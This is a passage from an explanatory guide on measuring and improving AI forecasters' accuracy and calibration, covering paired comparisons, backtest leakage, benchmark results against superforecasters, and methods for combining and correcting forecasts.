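Some questions are much harder than others. In Murphy's data, differences between questions account for 62% of the variation in scores, while differences between forecasting methods account for less than 3%. A forecaster who happens to get easier questions can therefore look better than a more skilful one.

Murphy's system had an overall Brier Index of 73.3 and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 70.5, a gap of 2.8 points. But Grok had answered only the first batch of questions, on which Murphy's system scored 71.9. The gap on that batch was 1.4 points and could easily have been due to chance.

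A paired comparison averages the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question, and it can detect a gap that separate intervals don't show. In the study of Polymarket questions by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183, with a 95% interval from 0.173 to 0.193. Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.192, with an interval from 0.181 to 0.203. The paired difference of 0.009 in favour of the older model was statistically significant, even though the two intervals overlap heavily. Much of the luck affected both models alike, so it cancelled out when their scores were subtracted.

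Their data also suggest how many questions a comparison needs. Judging by the width of those intervals, squared errors on single questions had a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62. Measuring a difference to within 0.01 would then take about 1,200 questions if both models answer the same ones, or about 3,100 per model if they answer different ones. Both numbers would be higher if the questions were correlated.

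A paired comparison uses only questions that both forecasters answered, so missing answers can bias it. Li and colleagues had usable forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 1,152 of about 1,500 later questions. If a model tends not to give usable forecasts on hard questions, leaving those questions out makes it look better than it is.

### What to report

These are the figures a reader needs to judge a set of yes-or-no forecasts, filled in for the invented bot:

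| Figure | The bot's result |
|---|---|
| Number of questions, number of independent clusters, missing answers | 60, 60, none |
| Share of events that happened | 45% |
| Brier score, and the score for always giving that share | 0.203 and 0.248 |
| Log score, and the same baseline | 0.61 and 0.69 |
| ECE, the bins used, and the ECE that luck alone would produce | 0.117, six bins, about 0.10 |
| Signed overconfidence, with a 95% interval | +8 points (−3 to +19) |
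| AUROC | 0.75 |

A calibration report should include the reliability table, with the number of questions in each bin. For numeric forecasts, it should also include the percentile histogram and the coverage of at least two intervals, such as 50% and 80%. Any claim that one forecaster beats another needs the paired difference on shared questions, with an interval computed by resampling whole clusters.

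## Testing AI forecasters, and what the tests have found

Testers can collect outcomes through live tests or backtests. In a live test, the forecaster predicts events that are still undecided, and testers wait for them to resolve. In a backtest, testers use questions that have already resolved and try to restrict the forecaster to information from before the outcome. A backtest can show within hours whether a new prompt helps, while a live test of three-month questions takes three months, and by then the developer may have switched to another model.

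The weakness of backtests is leakage, when information about the outcome reaches a forecaster that isn't supposed to have it. Leakage makes a bot look more accurate than it is, and it can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a bot's 95% forecasts come true 80% of the time in live use. If half of its 95% forecasts in a backtest rest on pages that reveal the outcome, and those all come true, the observed frequency is 90%, so the bot appears overconfident by 5 points instead of 15.

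### How outcomes leak into backtests

A model's training data may reveal the outcome of a test question. Testers try to avoid this by using only questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, but companies often state cutoffs vaguely. The Kalshi questions that Nel used resolved between 1 October and mid-November 2025, and two of the five models have a listed cutoff of "October 2025".

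Memory seems to matter most for prominent events. Li and colleagues compared the most heavily traded third of the Polymarket questions in their study with the least traded third. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Brier score was 0.026 better on the heavily traded questions among those resolved by the end of 2024, but 0.019 worse among those resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards. All four Claude models shifted in this direction, as one would expect if they remembered big events but not obscure ones.

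*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), which Li and colleagues cite, found that telling a model to ignore an outcome it learned in training doesn't reproduce the forecasts of a model that never learned it. The instruction leaves its weights unchanged, so the outcome can still affect which arguments the model favors. Correcting for that influence requires guessing what the model would have predicted otherwise, and may make its forecasts too uncertain.

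Search results are another source of leaks. A search for news about the strike ballot may return a report of the strike itself. Filtering by publication date removes the obvious cases, but a newspaper may have published a page on 3 March and rewritten it on 20 March, after the strike began, without changing the date. A list of recent headlines beside an old article can also reveal the answer.

Some developers add a second model that checks each search result for information from after the forecast date. In two search-based systems, the AIA Forecaster and Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, developers still found leaks in about 1.5% to 1.65% of search results. If a bot reads 20 results per question and each independently has a 1.5% chance of a leak, about 26% of questions will have at least one. The true share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster on the same questions. Also,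 not every leak reveals the whole answer.

A frozen archive gives stronger protection. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built one from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. Every document has a timestamp, and the database blocks anything written after the chosen date, so the test doesn't depend on the model following instructions. They tested nine small open-weight models on 216 Polymarket questions, with the date set to the day before each market closed. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, most of all Qwen3-32B's, which fell from 0.234 to 0.179. When the archive contained only speculation about the event, reading it made forecasts worse.

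The choice of questions can also leak information about outcomes into a test. Ye and colleagues chose questions partly by how strongly the archive supported the outcome that later occurred, which favours models that read the archive. They also balanced the outcomes, so about half the test questions resolved "no", compared with 83% in the original pool. After such balancing, events given a 17% chance by a forecaster who was calibrated on the original pool would happen about half the time, so a balanced test can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated on ordinary questions.

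Even a backtest without leaks can mislead if the developer uses it too often. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, forecasting start-ups replay the same past questions with different instructions to see what would have worked. A developer who tries 50 equally good prompts on 200 questions and keeps the best may see the Brier score improve by up to 0.02 from luck alone, assuming the prompts' errors differ about as much as those of the models in the Polymarket study. Testing the chosen prompt once on questions held back for that purpose avoids this problem, as does a live test.

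### Accuracy compared with skilled humans

ForecastBench is a live test that takes half of its questions from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

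"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", because it means only that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than AI superiority. It also warns that the statistical comparison with superforecasters becomes less reliable over time, since it last collected their predictions in 2024. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

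FutureEval, the series of bot tournaments run by Metaculus, puts the same questions to humans and bots in the same period. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, compete as a team against the ten bots that did best on the other questions. Metaculus gives the bot team's average score per question for each season, where zero means equal performance:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
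|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Its interval is estimated from the reported p-value of 0.935. The change since spring could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

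On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the Pros gave it 70%, a score of −1.25 means the bots gave it about 69%, and a score of −20 means about 57%. The bots have closed most of the gap, though the spring interval still allows a Pro lead of several points.

Individual comparisons are less favourable to the bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the shared questions. Wilson reports that by summer only four did. The spring bot team did better than the Pros on numeric questions (+3.47) and worse on yes-or-no (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02). But there were only 21 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into these differences.

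In September 2026, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. First place in a large contest is weak evidence of skill, because luck plays a big part in which good forecaster wins. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches but concludes that AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

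There is less evidence on conditional questions, such as whether measles cases will exceed 100 if parliament passes a vaccination law, than on the ordinary questions used in all the tests above. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found models significantly worse at them, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters.

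### Objections to the parity claim

The sharpest criticism of ForecastBench's result has come from Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Hatch, who heads the company, points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that newer models and superforecasters have answered no questions in common. Hatch wants a contest in which both answer the same questions, with the same start time, information and scoring rules.

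ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty so that it can compare people and AI systems that answered different questions. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score on the same questions from the forecaster's. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 57 market questions that have resolved, and the market had 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017, meaning they beat the market.

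The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's lead doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked this using 423,396 resolved forecasts. The average forecaster did better relative to the market on questions where the market was uncertain, so the mix of questions matters. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix changed their score by only 0.0006. This supports the adjustment on market questions, though 57 questions are too few to measure human skill precisely.

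Even the adjusted comparison can mislead when it uses ForecastBench's published index. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their adjusted score hadn't changed. To turn that score into an index, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all its market questions, and that average rose by 37% over the same period.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also criticizes the conditions in 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas the company has them work in teams. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, about eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in even a basic commercial project. The comparison is therefore between 2026 systems, many of which combine several models, and superforecasters without their usual methods. It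 can show how the systems compare with those 2024 forecasts, but not with the best that a superforecaster team could do.

The company also objects that some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, can be answered largely from databases. Its clients more often ask about new political situations with little data. This difference limits how far the ForecastBench result applies, but it doesn't show that AI systems do worse on those harder questions.

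Pros and bots compete on the same questions in FutureEval, so the objection about different questions doesn't apply. In July 2026 Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that Pros had won every contest "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results don't fit that description. Hatch notes, however, that Metaculus Pros aren't Good Judgment superforecasters.

### What a model adds to the market price

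On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. The price works as a probability, so a model can copy it. Good Judgment quotes the ForecastBench team's finding that GPT-4.5 nearly did this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Copying earns a good score. In August 2026, Dominus calculated that someone who submitted every price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, higher than most systems:

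| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't shown the market price. When they were shown the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than copying the price.

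Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts individually. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The market benchmark in this test was the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price that forecasters were shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. A system that can search the web might find the newer price, but a model working only from the prompt can't.

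Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the newer price when tested without the correction (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus argues that testing these two separately was justified because others had already singled them out. This defence is weak for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system for scoring well, probably on many of the same questions.

There are good replies to the objection about copying market prices. A market price is public evidence, and a forecaster who ignores it will usually do worse. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A system may also arrive near the price by its own research, so a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying. Dominus acknowledges that the Forecasting Research Institute had already published the effects he describes.

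Whether the objection matters depends on how the forecasts will be used. Someone who wants the best forecast of an election should give the model the market price. A company that wants to know whether its own product will ship by June has no market price to give, so the model's score without one is more relevant. The distinction also matters for calibration, because a model that copies a calibrated market will look calibrated even if its own probabilities would not be.

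The *Financial Times* found a similar dependence when it backtested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based estimates, while superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market put it in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but that gives a forecast of 100% an advantage of less than 0.01 on the Brier score over one of 92%. One correct forecast also can't show that certainty was justified.

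### What calibration studies have found

None of the scores above measures calibration alone. Forecaster C, for example, is overconfident and has a Brier score of 0.192, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 62% on half of the hundred days and 18% on the other half would get the same score. So two forecasters at "parity" may need quite different corrections. Studies that measure calibration tend to use older models, and many test a model's confidence in its own answers instead of its forecasts of future events.

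Michael and colleagues studied 11 models from 2024 and 2025, after registering their analysis plan so that they couldn't choose the analysis to suit the results. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Like people in psychology studies from the 1970s, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Most models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where average accuracy was 59%, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

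Part of this effect can come from how researchers define difficulty. Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If researchers call the 20 missed questions "hard", the forecaster looks very overconfident on them and underconfident on the rest.

The life-table test, in which models guessed a person's age at death, avoids that problem because its difficulty is known in advance. The models were far too confident when a guess had to be right to within one year. When it only had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, giving an average probability of 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the true probability, but not by enough.

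On this test, the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3, the least calibrated, was about 80% confident on average, even though the best possible guesses would have been right 57% of the time. Its confidence hardly changed with how hard the question was. The comparison doesn't prove that reasoning caused the lower error, since the reasoning models were also generally newer and stronger. Some models may also have seen the life tables in training.

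Newer models can still be overconfident about their own answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was in Dai and Wang's 2026 tests.

Nel's KalshiBench study tested how well five models from 2025 forecast future events without web search. Claude Opus 4.5's results are the most usable. It was overconfident at both ends of the scale, and events it put below 10% happened 19% of the time. The mix-up between confidence in an answer and the probability of "yes" that probably spoiled GPT-5.2's results seems to have affected the other three models too. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on only 15% of the answers it gave with over 90% confidence, yet only 31% of the events to which it supposedly gave a probability above 90% happened.

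Prophet Arena, a live benchmark that also uses Kalshi questions, gave models news reports and market data. Its 2025 report described many models' calibration errors as small. The models had more information and could rely on the market's probabilities, so the different result doesn't necessarily mean they were better at judging their own uncertainty.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published their Polymarket results by category. These are the Brier scores of three Claude models on the later questions, again without search:

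| Category | Questions | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 |

Scores vary much more between categories than between most of the models. But the category differences don't show where the models are better calibrated, or even where they are more skilful. If 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", someone who always answered 15% would score 0.1275, about the same as the models. The large gap between the two Opus models on geopolitics is based on only 34 questions.

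Across all categories, the study found a calibration error for Claude Opus of 0.012 on the later questions (95% interval 0.007 to 0.021). This is an average squared gap, so the typical error is about 11 percentage points. On questions resolved by the end of 2024, the calibration error was larger, at 0.023, though discrimination was better. One possible explanation is that the model partly recalled some of the earlier events and gave overconfident forecasts as a result.

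The newest models in the Polymarket study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, are no longer Anthropic's latest. Their results are a reason to test a new model's calibration, but they aren't a good estimate of how well calibrated that model will be.

### Why some models look overconfident and others hedge

Li and colleagues describe the Claude models as converging on "the same hedged predictions", which seems to contradict Nel's finding of overconfidence. Their evidence is that the average correlation between the four models' errors rose from 0.53 on earlier questions to 0.75 on later ones. Models that were overconfident about the same things would also make similar errors, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the models were hedging. Forecasts near 50% wouldn't show it either, because they may be right for a model with little information. To show that a model hedges too much, researchers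 would need to find, for example, that its 60% forecasts come true 80% of the time.

The studies disagree partly because they define confidence differently. The average probability of "yes" may be close to 50% even if every forecast is extreme, while the average confidence in the favoured answer can't be below 50% on yes-or-no questions. A model's stated confidence may also measure something different from what the researchers intended, as probably happened in KalshiBench.

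The same model can look underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. About half of the market questions on ForecastBench have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, according to Dominus. A model that never goes below 5% will look underconfident on questions where the event has a 1% chance. The same model may look overconfident on close contests if it gives 80% to favourites that win 60% of the time.

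Models often report 80% to 100% confidence after answering a quiz question, as described earlier, but forecasting prompts can make them more cautious. The prompt Metaculus gives its own bots asks for a scenario leading to each outcome and recommends extra weight on the status quo. That extra weight should help when change is rare, but it could also make a bot too slow to recognize a change.

A model without current news should usually stay close to the base rate, and it will be overconfident if it forecasts as though it were well informed. Search can supply real evidence that justifies a more extreme forecast, but it can also supply rumours that the model takes too seriously. That would fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that forecasts were worse where their archive held only speculation.

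Averaging several forecasts pulls the result toward the middle. If one run finds a crucial document and gives 95%, while another misses it and gives 55%, the average is 75%, even though the document may justify 95%. This may have affected the FutureEval bot team, whose forecast on each yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the teams' average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were larger.

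One would expect that pattern if the bots hedged more than the Pros. For example, if the Pros give an event 90% and the bots give it 85%, the bots lose 5.7 points to the Pros if it happens and gain 40.5 if it doesn't. The bots would then lose most of the questions but could still draw level overall. Other differences between the teams could produce the same pattern. To find out which team was better calibrated, the testers would have to compare each team's probabilities with how often the events happened.

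## Combining forecasts and correcting them on resolved questions

An AI forecaster can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs. Murphy ran the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster five times on the question about WorldAtlas and the "Gulf of America", with the same model and instructions each time. The run described earlier ended at 28%. In the other four, the forecaster missed the problem with the site's fixed maps, and its forecasts averaged about 64%.

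*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) lists three causes of such differences: missed information, too much weight on a wrong base rate, and randomness in how a model generates text. The system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, starts ten agents that search the news independently. A supervising model then tries to settle their disagreements, and a formula pushes the result away from 50%.

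The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster works in up to ten steps. At each step, the model rewrites a short summary containing a probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping this summary reduced the standard deviation between runs on market questions from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0 and improved the overall Brier Index by 3.0 points. With GPT-5.4, it improved neither measure.

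### Why averaging lowers the expected Brier score

Suppose three runs put the chance of a strike at 20%, 30% and 55%, which averages 35%. These are the Brier penalties:

| Outcome | Average penalty of the three runs | Penalty of the 35% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No strike | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Strike | 0.444 | 0.422 |

The averaged forecast does better by 0.022 either way. That is no accident, because of an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994:

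(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast of run i, p̄ is the mean forecast and y is the outcome. The last term measures how much the runs disagree and can't be negative, so the mean forecast's score is never worse than the average score of the runs. This also holds for the log score, though the size of the gain is different.

The mean can still score worse than the best run. In the WorldAtlas case, the mean was 57%, for a penalty of 0.325. The run that gave 28% had a penalty of 0.078, but nobody could have known in advance to trust that run.

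Extra runs soon add little. If the runs scatter independently around the model's average with variance s², averaging K runs gives an expected Brier score s²/K worse than averaging infinitely many. Five runs therefore achieve 80% of the possible improvement over a single run, and ten achieve 90%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run of the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. This implies that the runs had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and that averaging an unlimited number of them would have lowered the score only to about 0.1135.

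### Mean, median or log-odds mean

The obvious alternatives to the mean are the median and the log-odds mean, which averages the forecasts' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. They usually agree, but not when one run is far from the others:

| Runs | Mean | Median | Log-odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 55% | 35% | 30% | 34% |
| 95% four times, 50% once | 86% | 95% | 91% |
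| 30% four times, 99.9% once | 44% | 30% | 67% |

The second row could come from a run that crashed and returned 50% by default. Murphy points out that such a forecast distorts the log-odds mean less than the ordinary mean. But the log-odds mean is more sensitive to extreme forecasts, as the third row shows. A forecast of 99.9% has log-odds of 6.9, enough to outweigh four moderate forecasts, and a forecast of exactly 100% would outweigh any number of them.

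The log-odds mean also lacks the guarantee for the Brier score, so its penalty can be higher than the average penalty of the forecasts it combines. If two runs give 50% and 99.9% and the event doesn't happen, their average penalty is 0.62, but the penalty for their log-odds mean of 97% is 0.94. The guarantee does hold for the log score. In Murphy's backtest, the log-odds mean was slightly better than the ordinary mean, but not consistently.

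The method of combining forecasts hardly matters for ten runs of the same system. Alur and colleagues got scores of 0.1140 from the mean, 0.1138 from the median and 0.1142 from a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts. The method matters more for a mixed crowd. On the same questions, the general public's median forecast scored 0.1450 and its mean forecast scored 0.1586. Wild guesses pull a mean toward the middle, because a forecast that should be 95% can be too high by at most 5 points but too low by up to 95.

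### Asking a model to settle the disagreement

Averaging treats a run that found the decisive document like any other. A supervising model could in principle read all the runs and work out which one is right. Alur and colleagues tried three versions:

| What the supervisor does with the ten runs | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Picks the best forecast | 0.1191 |
| Reads the reasoning and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
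| Finds disagreements, searches for evidence on them, then writes a forecast | 0.1125 |

The first two did worse than the plain mean. Picking one forecast gives up the benefit of averaging, and when the supervisor wrote its own forecast, it tended to give outliers too much weight. The third version had new evidence, and the system kept the plain mean unless the supervisor rated its confidence in its proposed change as "high".

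The supervisor improved on the mean by 0.0015, and Alur and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for that gain. They also report different scores in their two tables, 0.1182 and 0.1199, for what they describe as the same single-run baseline. That difference of 0.0017 is larger than the supervisor's gain, although a single run is noisier than an average of ten.

Murphy tried a supervisor modelled on this one, also able to run searches, and it did worse than the mean in preliminary tests. Murphy's supervisor saw each run's reasoning but not its probability, and Murphy doesn't mention the rule about high confidence, so the two results may not contradict each other. A developer who wants a supervisor should still compare it with the mean on resolved questions before paying for it.

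### Which forecasts to combine

Combining more runs of one model evens out the differences between them, but it doesn't correct mistakes they all make. Another model may not make those mistakes.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best way to divide five samples among five models, using 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. The best of the 101 combinations took two samples from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third best on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

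They chose the winning combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so a different mix might do best on other questions. They also work at Mantic, a forecasting company. But other research supports the general point. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) found that the choice of models in a crowd can matter more than their number, though picking the most dissimilar models didn't reliably help. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion between agents improves accuracy when they run on different models, but not when they are copies of the same one.

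Combining a forecaster with a weaker one can improve its score. Alur and colleagues tested this on 322 prediction markets, with forecasts for each at five dates. The market price scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126 (lower is better), but a weighted average with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster scored 0.106. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 and the market price 0.097, and mixing in the price made the AIA Forecaster's score slightly worse, at 0.079.

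### Why an average can be underconfident

Suppose two forecasters both start from a 50% chance of a strike. One hears from a union official and the other from a manager, and each arrives at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had heard both conversations should be more confident than that. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 7/3. If the two are independent, in the sense that neither makes the other more likely once it is known whether there will be a strike, the combined odds are

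(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9

or a probability of about 84%.

Treating forecasts as independent is a mistake if the forecasters share their evidence. If two forecasters both say 70% after speaking to the same official, they have only one piece of evidence, and the combined forecast should stay at 70%. Most cases fall between full independence and complete overlap. Ten independent forecasts of 70% would justify a combined forecast of 99.98%, but ten runs of one model share its training and probably find many of the same articles, so treating them as independent would make the combined forecast much too high.

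The combined forecast also depends on the base rate. If the base rate is 20% rather than 50%, a forecast of 30% means that the evidence pointed toward a strike, and two such forecasts with independent evidence support a probability of about 42%. A formula that only pushes probabilities away from 50% would instead move the forecast below 30%.

How far to adjust an average forecast depends on how much evidence the individual forecasts share, which is hard to observe directly. We can estimate the adjustment indirectly from resolved questions by checking, for example, how often events happened when the average was 70%.

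### Ways to correct a forecast

Platt scaling applies one rule to the log-odds of every forecast:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

A slope a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a slope below 1 pulls them in. The offset b raises or lowers all of them, which helps if events happen more or less often than the forecasts imply. The developer chooses the a and b that give the best log score on resolved questions. With a slope of 1.73 and no offset, the rule does this:

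| Original forecast | Log-odds | Log-odds × 1.73 | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | −2.40 | 8% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 85% | 1.73 | 3.00 | 95% |

Extremizing means pushing a combined forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying the average log-odds of the individual forecasts by a constant. Alur and colleagues show that this is the same as applying Platt scaling to that average, with the constant as the slope and no offset.

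Temperature scaling extends the idea to several options. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total, so the results add up to 100%. For a match with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, T = 2 gives 47%, 33% and 19%, while T = 0.5 gives 78%, 20% and 2%. On a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of 1/T and no offset. The formula is the same as for the temperature setting that controls a model's randomness, but here the developer fits T to outcomes.

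Isotonic regression replaces forecasts with observed frequencies, without assuming a formula, but never gives a higher forecast a lower corrected value. Where the frequencies are out of order, it merges neighbouring groups until they are in order. For the invented bot with 60 resolved questions from the section on measuring calibration, events happened 20% of the time after 10% forecasts but only 10% of the time after 20% forecasts, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both 15%. The bot's 40% and 60% forecasts both become 45%, and its 80% and 90% forecasts both become 75%. This flexibility can fix errors that a single slope can't, such as forecasts that are too high only above 80%. But it loses some discrimination, since the corrected forecasts no longer distinguish 80% from 90%. If every event in the top group happened, that group becomes 100%, and the first later event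 in it that doesn't happen incurs an infinite log penalty.

Capping limits how extreme a forecast can be. Aitchison and colleagues replaced anything below 5% or above 95% with those values, and Murphy's system normally uses limits of 2% and 98%. A cap limits the penalty when a forecast is wrong because of a misread question or a false report. Lowering a 99.5% forecast to 95% improves the expected log score if more than about 2% of such forecasts fail. In Metaculus' survey of bot makers after the autumn 2025 tournament, capping had a correlation of 0.48 with score among the prize winners, stronger than any other practice. That doesn't prove capping improved their scores, and a 5% floor would make forecasts of rare disasters far too high.

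### When a correction does harm

All these methods except capping can work in either direction, and using the wrong one is costly. Say a bot is overconfident, so that events it calls 85% happen 70% of the time. A slope of 1.73 turns the 85% into 95%, which is 25 points off instead of 15:

| Forecast for events that happen 70% of the time | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
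| 70% | 0.210 | 0.61 |
| 85%, uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.68 |
| 95%, after a slope of 1.73 | 0.273 | 0.93 |
| 50%, for comparison | 0.250 | 0.69 |

The "corrected" forecast is now worse than answering 50% every time. This bot needed a slope of about 0.49.

The direction of the correction isn't obvious in advance. Alur and colleagues found that their system hedged, which calls for a slope above 1. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes overconfidence as the main fault of models after post-training, which calls for a slope below 1 (a temperature above 1). Both can be right, because the second paper covers models' confidence in their answers to questions, not averaged forecasts of events. But applying the correction from one task to the other would make calibration worse.

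### What corrections have achieved

Alur and colleagues compared several corrections on the 498 ForecastBench questions. Some had a constant set in advance. They fitted others to the same question set, leaving out each question when scoring it, or to a different set of forecasting questions published by other researchers. These are the Brier scores:

| Correction | Constant set in advance | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on a different set |
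|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | | |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | | |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line (least squares) | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The constant, √3 (about 1.73), came from earlier theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden. Using it improved the score by 0.0064, more than averaging ten runs did. Platt scaling kept about half of its gain when it was fitted to the other question set. Isotonic regression kept hardly any of its gain, probably because its steps had matched quirks of the questions used for fitting.

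A slope of 2.27 would have been best for these questions, so the averaged forecasts were clearly underconfident. The superforecasters' median forecasts were also underconfident, with a best slope of 1.72. This suggests that part of the underconfidence came from combining forecasts rather than from anything peculiar to language models.

The table doesn't make clear whether the supervisor still helps after the correction. The uncorrected score of 0.1140 is for the plain mean, without the supervisor, but the corrected score of 0.1076 is also the score reported for the full system, with the supervisor.

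Metaculus found a larger gain when it applied Platt scaling to bot forecasts from its first two tournaments of 2025. The Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, both statistically significant. Many of these bots were simpler than the AIA Forecaster, so their forecasts may have needed more correction.

Platt scaling may improve a stronger model's forecasts less. Murphy found no statistically clear overall improvement from it when the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the model was given the market price and by 1.48 when it wasn't. At an index of around 70, these gains lower the Brier score by about 0.004 and 0.009. The gain is smaller with the market price because the price is already fairly well calibrated.

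"No clear gain" doesn't mean that the forecasts were calibrated, though. Murphy mentions that the model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics that ForecastBench also uses for its weather questions. One slope for everything can't fix both. (The next section covers corrections for separate groups.)

### How many resolved questions a correction needs

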